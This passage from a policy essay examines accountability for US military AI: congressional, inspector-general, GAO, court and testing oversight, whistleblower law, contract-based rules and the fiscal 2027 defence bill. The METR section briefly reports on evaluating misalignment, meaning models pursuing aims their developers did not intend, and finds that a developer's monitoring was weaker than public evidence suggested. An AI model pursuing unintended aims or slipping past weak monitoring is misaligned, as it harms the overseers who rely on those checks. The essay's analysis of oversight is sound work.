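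Amodei, by contrast, went on criticising the government, and a judge blocked the sanctions less than a month after they began. China's system combines strong state control over companies with very little accountability to the public. The United States is still far from that, mainly because a company can sue and its executives can speak freely. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, they will keep those rights, but a defense secretary will have much more freedom to exclude a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms.

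## How can accountability be kept when the work is secret?

Several US bodies can examine classified work that journalists and plaintiffs never see, and could in principle catch a developer's mistakes without exposing secrets. But their powers differ a lot, and most of these bodies depend on the executive branch for access, staff or permission to publish.

### Who can look inside

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can publish |
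|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services and intelligence committees of Congress | Classified briefings and documents, though officials tell only a few leaders about the most sensitive operations | Testimony and documents, by subpoena | Hearings and reports, usually after officials have removed secrets |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Almost all Department records, unless the defense secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds | Company records, by subpoena | Public versions of its reports |
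| GAO, Congress's audit office | Agency records, with weaker access to intelligence work | Records, by suing an agency, but not changes in policy | Public versions of its classified reports |
| Federal courts | Secret evidence, which a judge can read privately | Changes in conduct, by binding order | Rulings with secrets removed |
| The Pentagon's weapons-testing office | Test data on major weapons | Adequate test plans, which it must approve | An unclassified annual report |

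Congress has strong powers, but on military AI it has mostly asked for reports. The annual defence act for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). One of the most useful provisions concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review such weapons, but lets them skip the review for "urgent military need". Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed the review, and that in 2023 it would not say whether this was still true.

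The Department must now tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the policy. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the Department expects it to last. It must be unclassified, with any secrets in a separate annex. However, the act doesn't require another notice if the Department extends the waiver, so a short waiver could be extended for years without the committees being told.

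The act's rules for AI models are slower and vaguer. The Department has until June 2027 to write a standard way of assessing its models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. By then, developers will probably have replaced most of them. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, so a small targeting team could use a very powerful model that doesn't qualify. The act also created a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, but gave it no staff or budget. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, but at the end of June 2026 there was no public evidence that the committee existed.

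Congressional committees have exposed serious misconduct in secret programmes. In December 2014 the Senate intelligence committee published a summary, about 500 pages long, of its inquiry into the CIA's torture of prisoners. The inquiry took more than five years, during which CIA officers searched computers used by the committee's staff. The full report is still secret. Congress has published nothing comparable on military AI. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with developers on secret safety measures while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy.

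The inspector general is closer to the Pentagon's work but easier to remove. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies. The office can still criticise the head of its own department. In December 2025 it published a report criticising Pete Hegseth for using the messaging app Signal to share details of a planned strike, although he had declined to be interviewed.

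An older audit shows what the inspector general can do about AI-related equipment. The 2022 audit examined an augmented-reality headset that Microsoft was developing for soldiers under a contract worth up to $22 billion. It found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset in battle. The following year, a congressman revealed that the headset had left most of the soldiers who used it with at least one physical impairment, according to Toh and Ayoub.

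GAO found that the Pentagon's spending on technology through other transaction agreements grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. About half of these agreements go to groups of companies, sometimes in ways that hide all the members or how they divide the money. GAO concluded that this makes it harder for Congress and taxpayers to understand what the Pentagon is investing in. If auditors cannot tell which company did the work, they will have trouble judging how well it was done.

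The weapons-testing office is the closest the Pentagon has to an independent evaluator with security clearances. Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support, although it oversees 268 weapons systems. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Some alternatives have a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing such models.

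Judges can read secret evidence privately, and their rulings bind the government. In 2011 the special court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance ruled that part of the NSA's collection of internet messages violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court had heard only from the government. The public learned of the ruling in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked details of the agency's programmes. A secret court can restrain an agency, but its rulings do little for public debate while they remain secret.

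Toh and Ayoub note that courts almost never examine how the military conducts a war. Procurement disputes are easier to bring to court. The 2018 law under which the Pentagon excluded Anthropic lets the government show judges classified evidence that the company cannot see. That power mattered little in the California case, where the government filed its record publicly, but secret evidence could decide a future dispute.

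### Judging evidence that the public cannot see

Private evaluators have no legal right to inspect a developer's models, but a developer can invite them to do so. In October 2026 the research organisation METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR based its judgement partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

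METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

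Readers therefore learned something important about material they could not see. METR's judgement is also more believable because it was unwelcome to the company that had given METR access.

Still, readers cannot check whether METR interpreted the examples fairly. Anthropic does not have to give METR access next time, and METR cannot fine the company or order it to improve its monitoring. In Mark Bovens's terms, METR can question and judge a developer, but somebody else has to impose the consequences.

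The review also covered a company's secrets rather than the government's. Anthropic can decide for itself to share confidential material, but only the government can let an evaluator see how the military uses Claude on a classified network. Officials could then forbid the evaluator to publish anything. A similar review of military work would need an advance agreement that the evaluator could publish its overall judgement once officials had removed the secrets. GAO's public versions of classified reports show that this can be done. But GAO answers to Congress, and a private evaluator would have less power to resist excessive deletions.

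### Protected channels for insiders

Employees may discover a problem long before an auditor does. Whether the law protects them depends on what they know and whom they tell.

Intelligence agency employees and contractors cannot lawfully give classified information to a reporter, but they can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

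Officials can still obstruct this channel, as its best-known use shows. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for several weeks. The complaint eventually reached Congress and led to Trump's first impeachment.

A separate law forbids most other defence contractors to punish employees who report gross waste, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO or certain managers at their own company, among others. But the law refers to contracts and grants, so it may not protect people working under an "other transaction" agreement, the form the Pentagon used for its 2025 AI awards.

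Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected AI employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that their company is breaking SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally.

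Two exceptions in SB 53 favour military work. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the act offers little help to an employee who thinks the Pentagon is using a model lawfully but recklessly. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The second exception is a potential shield, because a similar developer without a government contract could not use it.

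A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group introduced it in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or serious dangers to the public or national security. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, and companies could not make them sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed it. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary, the Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would only direct GAO to study the Department's whistleblower protections and its use of non-disclosure agreements.

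### Keeping the tie out of a developer's other business

Better oversight of classified work would not stop a military tie from protecting a developer's civilian products. A law can prevent that by exempting military uses rather than military suppliers, as the EU's AI Act does. This does little harm to security, since the armed forces can still use a model that doesn't meet the civilian rules. But the exemption leaves some of the most dangerous uses with the weakest public oversight, and it can be hard to apply when soldiers and consumers use the same model. Toh and Ayoub want Congress to set up a commission to study the risks of this shared use and whether separate military models would reduce them.

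US procurement policy is moving towards applying military terms to civilian work. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The clause would extend the Pentagon's any-lawful-use approach to civilian purchases and prohibit AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. A term that the Pentagon justified by the needs of war could then apply to civilian offices, such as one that processes benefit claims.

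Publishing more about the contracts would help outsiders judge what a developer has agreed to. Toh and Ayoub propose that agencies release unclassified summaries of their high-impact AI systems, with links to procurement records and an explanation of how they managed the risks. Officials could object that an enemy could learn from even a summary which tasks the military gives to AI, and companies could object that it would help their competitors. Both objections justify leaving out technical details, but they are much weaker as reasons to withhold a clause on domestic surveillance.

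The partial release of OpenAI's terms shows both the value and the limits of disclosure. Critics got better wording within days because they could read the terms that were released. But OpenAI never identified the type of contract, and Tillipman points out that outsiders can't tell whether its limits are enforceable without knowing the type. Between 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon also removed some contracts from public databases, including ones for drone and satellite surveillance.

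Another safeguard is to have one agency buy a technology and a different one regulate it, since a buyer that needs a product has a reason to overlook its faults. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it under a 1974 law and gave a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission authority over civilian reactors. Westinghouse and General Electric built reactors for power companies and also supplied the Navy. The new commission could regulate their civilian reactors without any authority over the Navy's. Critics have often accused the commission of being too close to the industry, so separation doesn't guarantee strict regulation.

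The government has moved AI testing closer to the agencies that buy the technology. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the White House told the defense secretary, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to write standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Biden administration had relied on a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to test frontier models. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who wrote that part of the assessment, generally supports the new approach because he thinks the government needs its own means of checking what it buys.

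He is right about military systems, since a civilian agency may not know how soldiers will use them. But the NSA also examines models before their public release, and an agency eager to use a model may be too forgiving of its faults. A separate civilian regulator would need its own experts and clearances, which would cost money and could delay releases.

Government ownership could create an even stronger conflict of interest. If the Pentagon held shares in a developer, it would both depend on the company's products and profit from its success. According to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026), the Senate's defence bill would limit the Pentagon's stakes in private companies, create an oversight board and require briefings.

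A government with several interchangeable suppliers has less reason to protect any one of them. The president already supports using several suppliers. The June memorandum describes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models from several companies. Maintaining more suppliers costs more, and each one is another possible target for spies. Switching between them can also be hard. By September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, but in late October Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. They add that in some cases the military relies so heavily on one supplier that it has little freedom to switch.

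Competition also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses some uses on principle. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". Having several suppliers is therefore good protection against a developer that has become too important to punish, but it weakens any developer that wants to limit what the military does.

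Toh and Mullins argue that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, especially the systems that hold military data. They accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. A 2022 review by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit shows the need for it. Contractors had left even basic details about their algorithms out of the forms meant to show that they followed the Pentagon's AI principles. The review also found that the Department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check compliance and depended on the companies to monitor themselves.

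The government will struggle to hire such experts when developers can pay them far more. The June memorandum allows special pay and calls for a reserve of AI specialists from outside government. A reserve is cheaper than permanent staff, but some of its members may work for the companies they would help to oversee. Experts also need access to the technology. When the Pentagon left maintenance of the F-35 fighter to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, it had difficulty overseeing repairs and controlling costs. The Senate's defence bill would help by making contractors justify restrictions on technical data.

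Congress had more expertise of its own before 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised legislators since the early 1970s. Toh and Ayoub propose a new science and technology hub because cuts to such offices have left lawmakers relying on experts with a stake in the rules.

Citizen suits let people go to court when an agency prefers not to act. Environmental groups won a $14.25 million penalty against ExxonMobil over pollution from a complex in Baytown, Texas, and a divided Fifth Circuit left the penalty in place in 2024. In the xAI case, the NAACP and its lawyers at Earthjustice are defending the right to bring such suits, and the judge has let theirs continue. Congress could strengthen that right by stating that the government cannot end a citizen suit just by objecting to it.

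A shutdown order could interrupt a service the military needs, but Congress can address that with narrow, temporary exemptions, as it has for power plants. The constitutional objection is harder to answer, because no statute can preserve citizen suits if the Supreme Court decides they take over the president's power. AI laws also give the public fewer rights than the Clean Air Act does. Under SB 53, for example, only the state attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its safety rules.

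### Why contracts are a poor substitute for legislation

Jessica Tillipman, who directs procurement-law studies at George Washington University, argues that the United States has started to regulate military AI by contract. One problem is that a contract binds only the parties that signed it. The surveillance limits in OpenAI's contract do not apply to Google or xAI, and OpenAI and the Pentagon can change them without asking anyone else.

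Contracts are also hard to enforce against the government. Officials usually decide whether a use is lawful, and the developer can dispute their decision only afterwards. The usual remedy under an ordinary federal contract is money, and under an "other transaction" agreement the developer has only the remedies it negotiated. The developer might be able to end the agreement, but only after the misuse has happened.

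A developer that controls the software can block a use before it happens. OpenAI says it keeps such control. But Hegseth's AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses, and Tillipman asks which term would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful request. The June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

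There is a good reason for this, since a company should not be able to switch off a system during an operation. But it also takes away a developer's most practical way to enforce its own limits. Someone else has to enforce those limits if the developer can't.

The memorandum gives that responsibility to commanders and the heads of agencies. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, to the extent the law permits. An agency can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers rather than to Congress. The memorandum calls for a classified annex and creates no rights enforceable in court.

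Civil-liberties groups were unimpressed by the memorandum, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses it of giving "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the other part of the assessment with Nguyen, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He approves of holding human commanders responsible but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy. Biden's memorandum also lacked independent checks, so the case for outside enforcement doesn't depend on who is president.

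Support for legislation extends beyond the Pentagon's usual critics. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on military AI belong in law and military doctrine. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters. Nguyen likewise wants Congress to write into law the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the Pentagon's revised rules on autonomous weapons.

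Legislation has its own weaknesses. Congress is slow, and detailed rules about AI can become outdated within months. A statute might also permit something a cautious developer would have refused. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, so Congress has to reconsider them. That would keep the rules current, but it would also give opponents a regular chance to let them lapse.

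### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The annual defence bill is the most likely way for such limits to become law soon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, finished on 10 June, would require autonomous weapons and related military AI to let human operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly was among those who pushed for humans to keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

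After a wrongful strike, an inspector general who could see the records would have a much better chance of finding out whether the model misread the evidence or an officer ignored a correct warning. But survivors would benefit only if the findings became public or a court allowed them as evidence. The bill also requires the weapons-testing office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, just as the Pentagon wants to cut that office's budget.

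The committee's text would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association. It also urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version, which is less detailed, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the human commanders or operators responsible for each use of force.

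The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, POGO reports. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July, when the motion got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Negotiators can still merge the House bill with the Senate committee's text. Those were still the two versions in mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 17 November, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to act.

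The final text could differ a lot from both. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the bill might include another attempt to override state AI laws, after negotiators dropped one from the previous year's version. If the new attempt succeeded, the act could tighten the rules on military AI but weaken state enforcement against the same companies' civilian products.
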